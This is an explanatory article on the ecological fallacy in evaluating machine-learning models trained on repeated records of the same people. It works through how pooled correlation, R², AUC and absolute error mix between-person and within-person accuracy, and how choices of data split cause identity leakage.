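# The ecological fallacy in machine-learning evaluation: between-person and within-person accuracy

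## Differences between people, changes within a person, and the ecological fallacy

Many machine-learning models are trained on repeated records of the same people, such as daily mood ratings with that day's phone data, diary entries with symptom scores, or hours of movement data from a wrist sensor. People differ from one another in their average level, which is between-person variation, and each person departs from their own average over time, which is within-person variation. Researchers usually test a model by computing a pooled score, which is a single figure, such as an average error or a correlation, calculated over all the test records. This score mixes how well the model tells people apart with how well it tracks each person's changes over time.

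Suppose a model predicts two users' sadness each day on a scale from 0 to 10. One user reports 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the other reports 7, 8 and 9 equally often. The model predicts 2 for the first user and 8 for the second every day. Its predictions are never off by more than one point, and their correlation with the ratings over all records is about 0.96. But because they are the same every day, its predictions can't show when either user becomes sadder. A clinician could use the model to decide which of the two needs an appointment first, but not to watch for a relapse.

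How good this model looks depends on the baseline, the simple prediction researchers compare it with. A population baseline predicts the same value for everyone, usually the training mean. In the example that mean is 5, which is off by two to four points each day. A personal baseline predicts each person's own past average or most frequent state, which is all the model in the example does. A model can beat a population baseline just by telling people apart, but to beat a personal baseline it needs some information about how each person changes.

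### Robinson's correlations and the origin of the name

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring something about individuals from a relationship that holds for groups. The term comes from sociology, where researchers often had census tables for areas but no data on the people living in them. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), called a correlation "individual" when each data point is a person and "ecological" when each data point is a group, such as a state described by two percentages. He observed that sociologists computed ecological correlations because they lacked individual ones, then drew conclusions about individuals without mentioning the substitution.

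His best-known example uses the 1930 United States census, for people aged ten and over. About 9.9% of the foreign-born could not read and write, against 3.1% of the native-born, so across individuals foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation of 0.118. Across the states, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions it was −0.619. Anyone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled in states where the native population was unusually literate. (Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and corrected −0.526 to −0.46. The sign stays the same.)

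Aggregating data can change the size of a correlation without reversing its sign. Robinson found that the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across census divisions.

Ecological and individual correlations can differ because a state's percentages depend only on its totals of foreign-born and illiterate people. The individual correlation also depends on how many people are both, and many different numbers fit the same totals. Robinson showed that the correlation across all individuals combines the ecological correlation with the average correlation within areas, with weights that depend on how strongly each variable clusters by area. He allowed that the ecological and individual correlations could be equal in theory, but thought the necessary conditions were far removed from real data.

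Robinson did not use the phrase "ecological fallacy", which Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces to a 1958 article by the sociologist Hanan Selvin on Durkheim's *Suicide*. Kurz traces the idea at least as far back as a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. In American voting-rights court cases, according to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), people still regularly use aggregate data to infer how racial groups voted, sometimes without asking whether the fallacy applies.

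### Fast typists and typing fast

When a dataset has repeated records for each person, the person is the group, as a state was for Robinson, and each record is a member of that group, as a person was in his analysis.

The standard illustration is about typing. The methodologist Ellen Hamaker used it in 2012, and Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) retell it in *Ecological fallacy*. When many people type for a minute, those who type faster make fewer errors, presumably because practice improves both speed and accuracy. If one of them types faster than usual, however, that person will make more errors. Both relationships are real, but using the comparison between people to advise someone to type faster to reduce errors would be wrong for practically everyone in the sample.

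Kurz simulated the pattern with 50 people measured 50 times each. On a single occasion, the correlation between speed and errors across people was −0.70, while the correlations within each person clustered around 0.3. The simulation shows that the two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs in the same dataset, so "the correlation between speed and errors" is ambiguous unless one specifies whether it is across people or within a person. It is not evidence about typists, because Kurz built these relationships into the simulation.

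The same error occurs with simple percentages. Hamaker and Hoekstra point out that if 20% of adults smoke, it does not follow that any given adult smokes 20% of the time.

### When results across people hold for one person

A result across people carries over to one person over time if the process is ergodic, a term psychologists took from thermodynamics. A process is ergodic if a snapshot of many people at one moment and a long record of any one person have the same averages, spread and correlations. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that an ergodic process must be stationary, meaning that its properties do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for every person.

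Homogeneity also requires everyone to have the same average. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a diary study in which every participant becomes less anxious after a drink, all by the same amount, yet the participants who drink more are more anxious than the others. Ergodicity fails because people's averages differ, even though the process within each person is identical. It also fails in any mood dataset in which some people are usually sadder than others.

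In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured the size of the mismatch in six existing datasets, each with between 63 and 535 people. Five contained repeated ratings of mood or symptoms, and one contained heart measurements. For each dataset, they computed the same statistics over time for each person and across people at each occasion.

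Across-person and within-person averages agreed well for 14 of the 15 variables, but correlations agreed less reliably. Fisher and colleagues compared the typical within-person correlation with the across-person correlation for nine pairs of variables and counted four pairs as agreeing. In one sample, for example, positive and negative feelings correlated at −0.50 across people and −0.58 within a person. The correlations differed more in the sample of people with anxiety or depression and healthy controls. There, depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the two main symptoms of depression, correlated at 0.75 across people and 0.47 within a person on average. For depressed mood and worry, the figures were 0.71 and 0.40.

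The most cited result is that correlations varied two to four times as much from one person to the next as from one cross-section to the next. Part of that gap follows from the design, since every cross-section in a sample contains the same people, which makes the cross-sections similar. The variation among people is more informative. The correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the two symptoms moved together closely in some people and barely at all in others. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that the correlation between fear and avoidance was positive in every cross-section, but absent in a subgroup of individuals and negative in a few, who seem to have approached situations more when they were afraid.

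Cognitive performance shows a similar pattern. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults do nine tasks on about 100 days. People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, and the general factor of intelligence reflects this tendency. The factor was much weaker in a single person's day-to-day changes than in the differences between people.

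In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), Adolf and Fried replied to Fisher and colleagues that inference from groups to individuals can still succeed if researchers account for how people differ or change. A randomised drug trial does this by design, so it supports a claim about the effect within the average person, provided effects are stable over time. With repeated records, the simplest such adjustment is to compare each person with their own average.

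### Fewer apps than usual

*Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* (Yang, Knights and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with phone data from 142 patients of Mindstrong Health, an American telehealth company for people with serious mental illness. Every 60 days for a year, patients rated from 0 to 4 how often they had little interest or pleasure in doing things. The company's software logged their phone use in the two weeks before each rating, including the number of different apps a patient opened in an hour. The analysis covered 982 records.

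The researchers split app count into each patient's own average and the departures from it, and entered both into one model. When patients used one app fewer per hour than was usual for them, their loss of interest was about 0.14 points higher (P = .01). The between-person association, which compares patients by their average app count, was not significant (coefficient 0.05, P = .51). A low app count may therefore be a symptom if it is a drop from the patient's usual level, and just a habit if it isn't.

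The raw correlation between app count and loss of interest, which combines between-person and within-person variation, was −0.01. A developer who screened possible inputs by raw correlation, which Yang and colleagues describe as common practice in the field, would have discarded app count. The two levels also gave different results for other inputs. Short phone sessions were associated with depressed mood only between people, while slow typing was associated with it only within people.

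The finding is modest. The two models contained twenty such coefficients between them, so a P value of .01 is less striking than it would be for a single coefficient. The estimated standard deviation of the within-person slope across patients, about 0.25, also exceeds the average slope of 0.14. This would mean that the relationship was reversed for a fair minority of patients, although the uncertainty around the standard deviation extends down to zero. Even so, a within-person average is still an average over people and may not describe any individual patient.

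### Which people and which days a test holds out

A model's score depends on which records its developers keep out of training. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows these choices on a grid of people by days. In the small version below, the model trains on the first four days of three people, and the remaining cells provide three different tests.

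| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | train | train | train | train | prospective | prospective |
| Person B | train | train | train | train | prospective | prospective |
| Person C | train | train | train | train | prospective | prospective |
| Person D | cross-sectional | cross-sectional | cross-sectional | cross-sectional | combined | combined |

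A cross-sectional test, which some papers call subject-wise, uses people who were not in the training data. It imitates screening, where a clinic applies a finished model to a new patient with no earlier ratings. A prospective test uses later records of people who were in the training data. It imitates monitoring, where a patient supplies ratings for some weeks and the model then has to track that patient from sensor data or text alone. A combined test uses later records of new people. It resembles a product that a company trains on this year's users and sells to different users next year.

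The most common method in general machine learning, a random record split (or record-wise split), is not on this grid. It assigns every cell to training or test by chance, so nearly everyone has records in both sets, and a model may train on a person's Thursday before it is tested on that person's Wednesday. This split matches the task of filling in days that a participant forgot to record, but few developers have that task in mind when they report an accuracy. The choice of split can change whether a model beats a baseline. Using daily diaries from people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), Ganesan and colleagues found that a model did better than the population baseline under a random record split but worse than the baseline on new people.

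The tests also differ in which baseline is available. In a prospective test, each person's past ratings provide a personal baseline, and a model that cannot beat it adds nothing to knowing how the patient usually feels. The new person in a cross-sectional test has no past ratings, so the natural comparison is the population baseline.

After choosing the right split, an evaluator still has to decide how to combine the results. Ganesan and colleagues distinguish capturing "who was higher" from capturing "when someone was higher", and a pooled score from any of the three tests can blend the two. A pooled score also gives each record equal weight, so people with more records affect it more. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes pooled metrics as measuring performance on a random held-out observation, and gives an example in which accuracy is 90% on a batch of 10 cases and 80%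 on a batch of 90. The average is 85% if the batches are weighted equally and 81% if the cases are. If each batch were one person's records, 85% would be the accuracy for the average person and 81% the accuracy for the average record.

### Fallacy, leakage and validity

Discussions of such tests often run together the ecological fallacy, identity leakage and ecological validity.

Identity leakage is a gain in test accuracy that comes from recognising people already seen in training, and it results from how the data were split into training and test sets. It can easily arise with speech. Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, measured pitch, loudness and word length in daily video diaries from 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Speakers' averages from one half of their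 recordings matched those from the other half almost perfectly, with a consistency of 0.975 or more. Daily departures from a speaker's own average were almost unrelated to that day's PTSD symptoms, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.04. These measurements therefore identify the speaker much better than they track daily changes in symptoms. Yeh and colleagues warn that if the same speakers appear in both training and test sets, a model may be picking up the person or even the microphone.

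Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use. Despite the similar name, it is largely unrelated to Robinson's ecological fallacy. Ganesan and colleagues call the cross-sectional and prospective splits ecologically valid and write that evaluation on a random split "suffers the ecological fallacy". On a stricter usage, the random split has leakage and low ecological validity, and the fallacy occurs only when someone treats the score as evidence about an individual's changes.

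The distinction matters in practice because the problems can occur separately. A cross-sectional test can be free of leakage and closely resemble screening, yet a reader can still mistake its pooled correlation for proof that the model tracks changes within a patient from day to day. A research team that only wants to fill gaps in its own participants' diaries can take the score from a random record split at face value, because predictions for that task can legitimately rely on recognising the participant.

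Applying Robinson's term to pooled scores extends its meaning. His ecological correlation had one data point per state and discarded everything inside the state, whereas a pooled score keeps every record, which makes it more like his correlation across all individuals. Similarly, *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) notes that the single coefficient in a pooled regression is a weighted average of the within-group and between-group coefficients. A pooled score therefore contains some information about change within persons, but the score alone doesn't show how much. When people differ from each other far more than they change, like the two users whose sadness stays near 2 and near 8, the differences between them dominate, and the pooled score comes close to the correlation of group means that Robinson warned about.

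## How a pooled score combines the two kinds of variation

How much of a pooled score comes from telling people apart depends on the metric, and for common metrics it can be calculated exactly with simple algebra. The examples here all use one invented dataset of 2,000 records, in which 100 people rate their sadness from 0 to 10 on 20 days each and a model predicts every rating.

The ratings have a variance of 4, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Call a single rating y, that person's average rating ȳ, and the average of all 2,000 ratings m. Then

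y − m = (ȳ − m) + (y − ȳ)

The term ȳ − m is the difference between this person's average and everyone's, and y − ȳ is the difference between the day's rating and this person's average. Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a product. Each person's daily differences add up to zero, so the products also add up to zero over that person's records, and the total variance equals the between-person variance plus the within-person variance. In the example these are 2.8 and 1.2, so the between-person share of the variance in the ratings, a, is 2.8/4 = 0.7.

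The variance of the predictions, p, splits the same way. Of the total of 2.5, 2.25 lies between people and 0.25 within them, so the predictions' between-person share, b, is 0.9. This model predicts about the same value for a given person every day.

### Correlation

Covariance is the average product of two variables' distances from their means, and it splits into a between-person and a within-person part for the same reason as variance. Dividing it by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation. Let r_between be the correlation between people's average ratings and their average predictions. Let r_within be the correlation between the daily departures of the ratings and those of the predictions, calculated over all records at once. The standard deviation of people's average ratings is √a times that of all the ratings, and the standard deviation of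 the departures is √(1 − a) times it. With b in place of a, the same holds for the predictions. The pooled correlation is then

r = √(ab) × r_between + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × r_within

Suppose r_between is 0.96 and r_within is 0.30. The between-person term is √0.63 × 0.96, or about 0.76, and the within-person term is √0.03 × 0.30, or about 0.05, so the pooled correlation is about 0.81. If the model could not follow anyone's changes at all (r_within = 0), the pooled correlation would still be about 0.76. If its predictions tended to move the wrong way from day to day (r_within = −0.30), the pooled correlation would be about 0.71.

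Two extreme models show the imbalance more clearly. One predicts each person's true average every day. Its pooled correlation is √a, or 0.84, higher than the 0.81 of the model that has some ability to follow change. (For the two users whose sadness stays near 2 and near 8, a is 0.93, which is why their pooled correlation was 0.96.) The other follows every rise and fall perfectly but gives everyone the same average. Its pooled correlation is only √(1 − a), or 0.55, even though a doctor watching for relapses would prefer it to the first model.

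This formula is Robinson's relation between individual and ecological correlations, rearranged. *Variance as a life history outcome* notes that his measure of clustering, the correlation ratio, is the square root of the between-group share. A reader who knows r, a, b and r_between can solve the formula for r_within, but the result is imprecise when the within-person term has a small weight. In the example, a pooled correlation printed as 0.81 could be anything from 0.805 to 0.815, so r_within could be anything from about 0.25 to 0.31. Few papers print a and b, so readers can seldom do this calculation.

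The formula is exact only if each person's average is weighted by their number of records. Robinson weighted his areas by population for this reason, but it made little difference. The correlation across the nine census divisions was 0.946 with weighting and 0.944 without. Weighting could matter more in a phone study where some people contribute five records and others ninety.

It is also exact only if r_within is calculated from the pooled departures, and many researchers use that name for something else. Ganesan and colleagues, for example, calculate a correlation for each person and average the results. The two figures agree when everyone's ratings and predictions vary by the same amount, but otherwise they can differ a good deal. Suppose 50 of the 100 people have large mood swings (a within-person variance of 2.2) and 50 have small ones (0.2), while the predictions vary equally for all.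 If the within-person correlation between predictions and ratings is 0.44 for each person with large swings and zero for the others, r_within is 0.30 but the average person's correlation is 0.22. Pooling gives more weight to people whose ratings change a lot, whereas averaging gives everyone equal weight, including people whose ratings hardly moved in three weeks and whose correlations are therefore mostly chance.

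Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, supply software for the version based on pooled departures. In their invented example of ten people with five records each, the correlation is 0.96 within people and 0.13 between their averages. Adding a constant to all of one person's values leaves the coefficient unchanged, so a model can be wrong about everybody's usual level and still score 1. Bakdash and Marusich warn that the coefficient falls to near zero when the relationship differs widely from person to person. A value near zero can therefore mean that the model tracks nobody, or that it tracks some people and gets others backwards. Bakdash and Marusich recommend plotting each person's data to find out which.

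### Squared error and R²

R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the overall mean and 1 for a perfect one. Let e = y − p be the error on one record and ē the person's average error, which is also the difference between the person's average rating and average prediction. By the same cancellation as before,

average of e² = average of ē² + average of (e − ē)²

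The ē² term is the error in people's levels, and the (e − ē)² term is the error in their departures from those levels. If the predictions are right on average over everyone, each term equals the variance of the ratings plus the variance of the predictions minus twice their covariance, calculated between people for levels and within people for departures. The error is 2.8 + 2.25 − 2 × 0.96 × √(2.8 × 2.25), or about 0.23, for levels and 1.2 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.30 × √(1.2 × 0.25), or about 1.12, for departures.

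| Invented dataset | Between people | Within people | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of ratings | 2.80 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Variance of predictions | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Correlation | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Mean squared error | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| R² | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

Predicting each person's true average would score higher than the model, whose pooled R² of 0.66 would impress most readers of a paper on mood prediction. The error in levels would be 0 and the error in departures would be the whole within-person variance of 1.2, so R² would be 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. In general, predicting true averages gives an R² equal to the between-person share of the outcome's variance, with no skill at tracking change. The model has a little of that skill, but it scores lower because its tracking removes only 0.08 from the squared error while its mistakes about levels add 0.23.

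Nobody knows a person's true average in advance, but a personal baseline, the average of their earlier ratings, comes close. If each person had supplied 20 earlier ratings, and neither their level nor the size of their daily swings had changed since, this baseline would add about 1.2/20 = 0.06 to the squared error. R² would be 0.685, still above the model's. Some researchers call the comparison between a model and this baseline "user lift".

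The boundary between levels and departures depends on the period the test covers. If a patient's sadness averages 4 in the training weeks and 6 in the test weeks, a decomposition of the test weeks alone treats the two-point rise as part of the patient's level, and so as a difference between people. For someone looking for relapses, that rise may be the most important change in the data. An evaluator who cares about slow changes should use a test period long enough to contain them, or measure departures from each patient's average in the training weeks.

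### AUC

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a day was bad, researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive record gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A random guesser gets 0.5. Since the AUC is a proportion of pairs, it splits by who is in the pair:

pooled AUC = w × AUC_same + (1 − w) × AUC_different

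Here w is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which both records come from the same person. AUC_same is the proportion of those pairs that the model orders correctly, and AUC_different is the proportion it orders correctly among pairs from two different people.

If each of the 100 people's 20 days is labelled positive when it was sadder than that person's median day, everyone has 10 positive and 10 negative days. This gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs of a positive and a negative day. Only 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 of them compare a person with themselves, so w is 1%. Under this labelling, with equal numbers of records per person, w is one divided by the number of people, so it shrinks as a study adds people. If a model orders every person's own days perfectly but also gives each person an arbitrary level, and the levels lie far apart, AUC_same is 1 and AUC_different is 0.5. The pooled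 AUC is then 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A pooled AUC can also overstate within-person accuracy when some people have more positive days than others, as they will if a day counts as positive whenever sadness exceeds a fixed value. Suppose half the people have 16 positive days out of 20 and the other half have 4, which is roughly what a cut at the overall mean would produce in this dataset. A model predicts one constant for everyone in the sadder half and a lower constant for everyone else. Of the million pairs, it orders 640,000 correctly and 40,000 wrongly, and 320,000 are ties. Its pooled AUC is 0.80, but its AUC for each person is 0.5.

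Advertising companies noticed the problem because it cost them money. An ad system chooses among ads for one user at a time, so predicting which users click more than others doesn't help it choose. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017), from the Chinese shopping site, reports that a better AUC in testing could go with worse results in production. It instead computes the AUC separately for each combination of user and ad position and takes a weighted average, called Group AUC. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017), from Taobao's owner, Alibaba, explains that the ordinary AUC mixes orderings within a user with orderings between users. Its new model raised the per-user AUC only from 0.597 to 0.608, but brought up to 10% more clicks per ad shown in an online test lasting almost a month. This is one comparison at one company, but it connects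 a within-user score to how often real users clicked.

Per-user AUC is now routine in that field. *Decoupled Multimodal Fusion for User Interest Modeling in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2025) and *SAILRec* (2026) both report it next to the pooled figure. However, naming is inconsistent. The Deep Interest Network paper simply calls its per-user average "AUC". *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that software libraries for recommender systems compute different quantities under similar names, with values including 0.688 from one library and 0.858 from another.

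Averaging per-person scores leaves out anyone whose days are all positive or all negative, because they have no pairs of positive and negative days to compare. In advertising, these are often users who never click. In a study of depression, they would include patients who were well or ill throughout, so the average would describe only patients who had both well and ill days.

The average within-group score also depends on how the groups are weighted. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, studied the same question with hospitals in place of people. They argued that a risk model should be able to rank patients of the same hospital, because doctors decide whom to treat within a hospital. For 2,081 patients with brain injuries in 35 European centres, the pooled concordance (a measure closely related to the AUC and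 suited to survival times) was 0.80. The average within centres was lower than this, at 0.75, when every centre counted equally, but higher, at 0.84, when centres with more precise estimates counted more. They preferred a method that allows for real differences among centres, which gave an average of 0.77 and a predicted range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new centre. For an individual user of a mood app, a similar range across users would be more informative than the average.

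An AUC calculated from only a few observations is unstable. If a person has one bad day and four good ones, their AUC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, unless there are ties. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) note that concordance may be too extreme in small clusters and propose an estimate that relies less on the few observed outcomes.

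### Absolute error

The mean absolute error is popular because it is in the units of the outcome, so an error of 0.9 means that predictions miss by 0.9 points on average. Unlike the mean squared error, it does not split into parts that add up to the total. If a person's errors on four days are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the mean absolute error is 1. The average error ē is also 1, and the departures from it are −1, −1, −1 and 3, with an average size of 1.5. These two parts add up to 2.5, not 1. With squares, the squared average error is 1 and the mean squared departure is 3, which add up to the mean squared error of 4.

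Researchers who want both levels therefore have to define two separate quantities, and the choice of definition can settle the result in advance. Ganesan and colleagues define between-person absolute error as the distance between a person's average rating and average prediction, |ē|, averaged over people. Their within-person version is each person's ordinary average of |e|, also averaged over people. For any person with n records,

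|ē| = |e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ| / n ≤ (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

because positive and negative errors can cancel in the sum on the left but not in the sum on the right. The two sides are equal only when no two errors have opposite signs. The absolute error of a person's mean can thus never exceed that person's average absolute error, and the inequality survives averaging over people. With these definitions the between-person error comes out no higher than the within-person error for every model on every dataset, including a model that guesses at random. The diary study shows this pattern in all three of its tests, and it is not evidence that the model is better at telling people apart. (The correlations in the same study are not subject to this constraint.)

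Another weakness of the uncentred within-person error is that it still contains the error in levels. It is identical to the pooled error if everyone has the same number of records. In the diary study, the numbers were unequal, but the two errors were still almost the same, at 0.654 and 0.656 for new people.

A centred absolute error avoids both problems. Subtract each person's average from their ratings, subtract each person's average prediction from their predictions, and take the mean absolute difference between the results:

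centred absolute error = average of |(y − ȳ) − (p − p̄)|

The centred error is 0 for a model that follows every change perfectly, however wrong its levels are. A model that gives a person the same prediction every day scores the average size of that person's departures from their own mean, which serves as a baseline. If the errors and ratings in the invented dataset are normally distributed, the pooled absolute error is 0.93 and the between-person error is 0.38. The centred error is 0.84, compared with 0.87 for flat predictions, so tracking change reduces the error by about 3%.

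The averages ȳ and p̄ are computed from the test records, so centring is a way to evaluate predictions, not to make them. It also needs a reasonable number of records per person. With only two, a departure on one day shifts the person's average by half its size, and centring then subtracts that half.

### Measurement noise

A within-person correlation of 0.30 does not have to mean that the model is bad. People fill in mood questions hastily, interpret the scale a little differently from one evening to the next, and round. Such noise lowers the correlation between a prediction and a rating even when the prediction matches the person's actual mood. The standard formula for this attenuation, as statisticians call it, is

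observed correlation = correlation with the true values × √reliability

where reliability is the fraction of the observed variance that is not noise. (The formula assumes that the noise is unrelated to the true values and to the predictions.)

Suppose half of the within-person variance in the example, 0.6 out of 1.2, is noise of this kind, so the reliability of a daily departure is 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.30 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.30/√0.5, or 0.42, with people's actual changes, and even a perfect model could score at most √0.5, or 0.71.

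Noise in the ratings barely lowers the between-person correlation, because that correlation uses averages. If the noise is independent from day to day, averaging 20 ratings reduces its variance from 0.6 to 0.03. People's averages then have a reliability of about 0.99, and the ceiling on r_between is above 0.99. So some of the gap between 0.96 and 0.30 would appear even with a model equally good at both tasks. Averaging does not remove a constant bias, though, so a person who always understates their sadness has a wrong average however many days they report.

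Noise in a model's inputs can have a similar effect. Ganesan and colleagues point out that errors in automatic transcription may affect the two levels differently. A dropped word or the noise of a passing truck is likely to matter less for a speaker's average over weeks than for one evening's recording.

Bakdash and Marusich mention that researchers can correct a within-person correlation for attenuation if they know the reliability. This must be the reliability of a person's departures from their own average, whereas a questionnaire's manual usually reports how well the questionnaire distinguishes people. Yeh and colleagues found near-perfect consistency in speakers' average pitch and loudness, but this is also between-person reliability, and it would be a mistake to use it for daily changes. One way to estimate within-person reliability is to ask about the same state twice in a short time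 and check how closely the departures agree.

The correction does not fully excuse a small correlation, because it assumes that the unexplained variation is noise, and some of it may be real change that the model misses. Patients and doctors who act on the predictions also still get the uncorrected errors. A small correlation can also arise because a person barely changed during the study. This is called restriction of range, and fixing it requires a longer study or a more variable sample.

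### Centring the predictors

Statisticians separated the two levels in regression long before anyone tested machine-learning models on diaries. Bellemare and Millimet (2025), in *Retrospectives*, trace the economists' version to Yair Mundlak's 1961 study of farm productivity. Well-managed farms may use more of some inputs and also produce more from the same inputs, so the effect of inputs estimated across farms can include some of the effect of the manager's skill. Comparing each farm with itself over time removes the effect of any manager traits that stay constant.

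The form that psychologists use puts both comparisons into one equation, as Yang and colleagues did for app counts. *Ordinal state‐trait regression for intensive longitudinal data* illustrates it with x as a person's mental focus and y as their happiness:

y = c + β_B × x̄ + β_W × (x − x̄) + error

Here β_B is the between-person slope and β_W is the within-person slope. The full model also gives each person their own starting level. Psychologists often call this step disaggregation, a term that appears in the title of a 2011 review by Patrick Curran and Daniel Bauer.

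In 1978 Mundlak proposed an equivalent form that keeps x and adds the person's average, x̄, as a predictor, as *Double Machine Learning meets Panel Data* (2024) explains. The coefficient on x is then β_W, and the coefficient on x̄ is the difference β_B − β_W. If that difference is zero, the two levels have the same slope and pooling does not distort it. In *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections*, Baltagi and Wansbeek (2025) count the result behind this form among the best known in their field. Researchers still use the form alongside machine learning. For example, *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026) applies it to quarterly bank records.

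Leaving out x̄ gives the pooled slope, which weights β_B by the between-person share of the variance in x and β_W by the rest. An evaluator can check a finished model this way by treating its predictions as x. In the invented dataset, β_B is 0.96 × √(2.8/2.25), or 1.07, and β_W is 0.30 × √(1.2/0.25), or 0.66. The pooled slope is 0.9 × 1.07 + 0.1 × 0.66 = 1.03. When the model's prediction for one person rises by a point from one day to the next, that person's rating rises by only two thirds of a point on average. The model still looks almost perfectly calibrated in the pooled data, because a slope of 1 means that a one-point rise in the prediction goes with a one-point rise in the rating.

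Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026), in *From Packets to Patterns*, applied Mundlak's decomposition to patterns that a neural network had extracted from students' encrypted phone traffic. The patterns were associated with stress mainly through differences between students, and with loneliness mainly through week-to-week changes within each student. They were associated with disturbed sleep in both ways. The analysis used 124 student-weeks from 25 students, about five weeks each. It measured associations, so it does not show how accurately the patterns could predict loneliness in a new week.

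When the decomposition is used for prediction, the average x̄ must come from records that precede the day being predicted, or the model has information from the future. A new patient has no such records on the first day, so the model has to start from the population's average until there are enough days to estimate what is usual for that patient.

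## Activity and Parkinson's disease from wearable sensors: when a model recognises the person

Wearable sensors record the same person many times, and developers often train models on these records to predict something fixed about that person, such as a diagnosis. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) showed how randomly splitting the records into training and test sets can make such a model look much better than it is. Their simplest example has four people, each with ten records and a constant walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, walk at 0.6 and 0.2.

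In a cross-sectional test, the model classifies someone whose records were not in its training data. The patients are slower on average, so it can get the fastest and slowest walkers right, but it will misclassify the slow healthy person and the fast patient. Saeb and colleagues put its accuracy at roughly 50%. Under a random record split, the model can learn from a person's other records that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it scores 100%. This is identity leakage, in which the model memorises the four people's speeds without getting better at diagnosing a fifth person.

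### Thirty people, six activities

To compare the two tests on real data, Saeb and colleagues used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. Each of its 10,299 records describes 2.56 seconds of motion with 561 numbers. The researchers used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to classify the activity in each record. They divided the records into parts called folds and tested the model on each fold after training it on the others.

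When the researchers split the records at random, the error was about 2% with only two people and hardly changed as they added more. In the cross-sectional test with two people, the model trained on one person and classified the other's activities with an error of 27%. With all 30 people, the error was 9% when the model trained on half of them and about 7% when it trained on 29.

Everyone performed all six activities in roughly equal amounts, so a model given only the identity of the person carrying the phone would be right about one time in six. The random record split also gives the model examples of how each person being tested walks or climbs stairs. This is a real advantage, and an app could obtain it by asking each new user to record a few minutes of every activity. For an app that has to work without this step, 7% is the better estimate.

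Some of the advantage of training on a person's own records may come from near duplicates, which would make it less useful. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable health monitoring, warns that neighbouring records can be nearly identical when their time windows overlap, and a random record split puts such records in both the training and test sets. Training on a person's first session and testing on a later one would show more clearly how much their own examples help.

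The 27% mostly reflects how little a model can learn from one person, so it doesn't measure how much worse a model does on a new user either. For a developer with data from 30 people, the relevant comparison is between 2% and 7%.

### When the label belongs to the person

With a diagnosis, all of a person's records have the same label, so recognising the person is enough to get every one of them right. Saeb and colleagues simulated this case with a simple equation for each measurement:

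value = a × diagnosis + b × person + c × record + d × feature

The diagnosis is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The person term is a random number that stays the same across a person's records, and the record term is a new random number for each record. This means b sets how much people differ for reasons unrelated to the disease, and c sets the within-person variation. The feature term is the same for everyone and matters little. The researchers fixed a at 0.5, varied b and c from 0 to 2, and generated 100 records of ten measurements for each of 4 to 32 people. They then tested the trained models on ten more simulated people to measure the true error for new patients.

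With few people, raising b alone did not increase the error under a random record split, because the training data already included everyone's peculiarities. In the cross-sectional test, the error rose steeply and was much closer to the true error. The gap between the two tests narrowed as the number of people grew, since individuals are harder to recognise in a larger group. A calculation shows how far a random record split can understate the error. If b is 2 and c is 0, patients and healthy people differ by half a standard deviation on each measurement, and the best possible rule would misdiagnose about 21% of new people. Yet a model tested on a random record split could make no errors, because all of a person's records would be identical.

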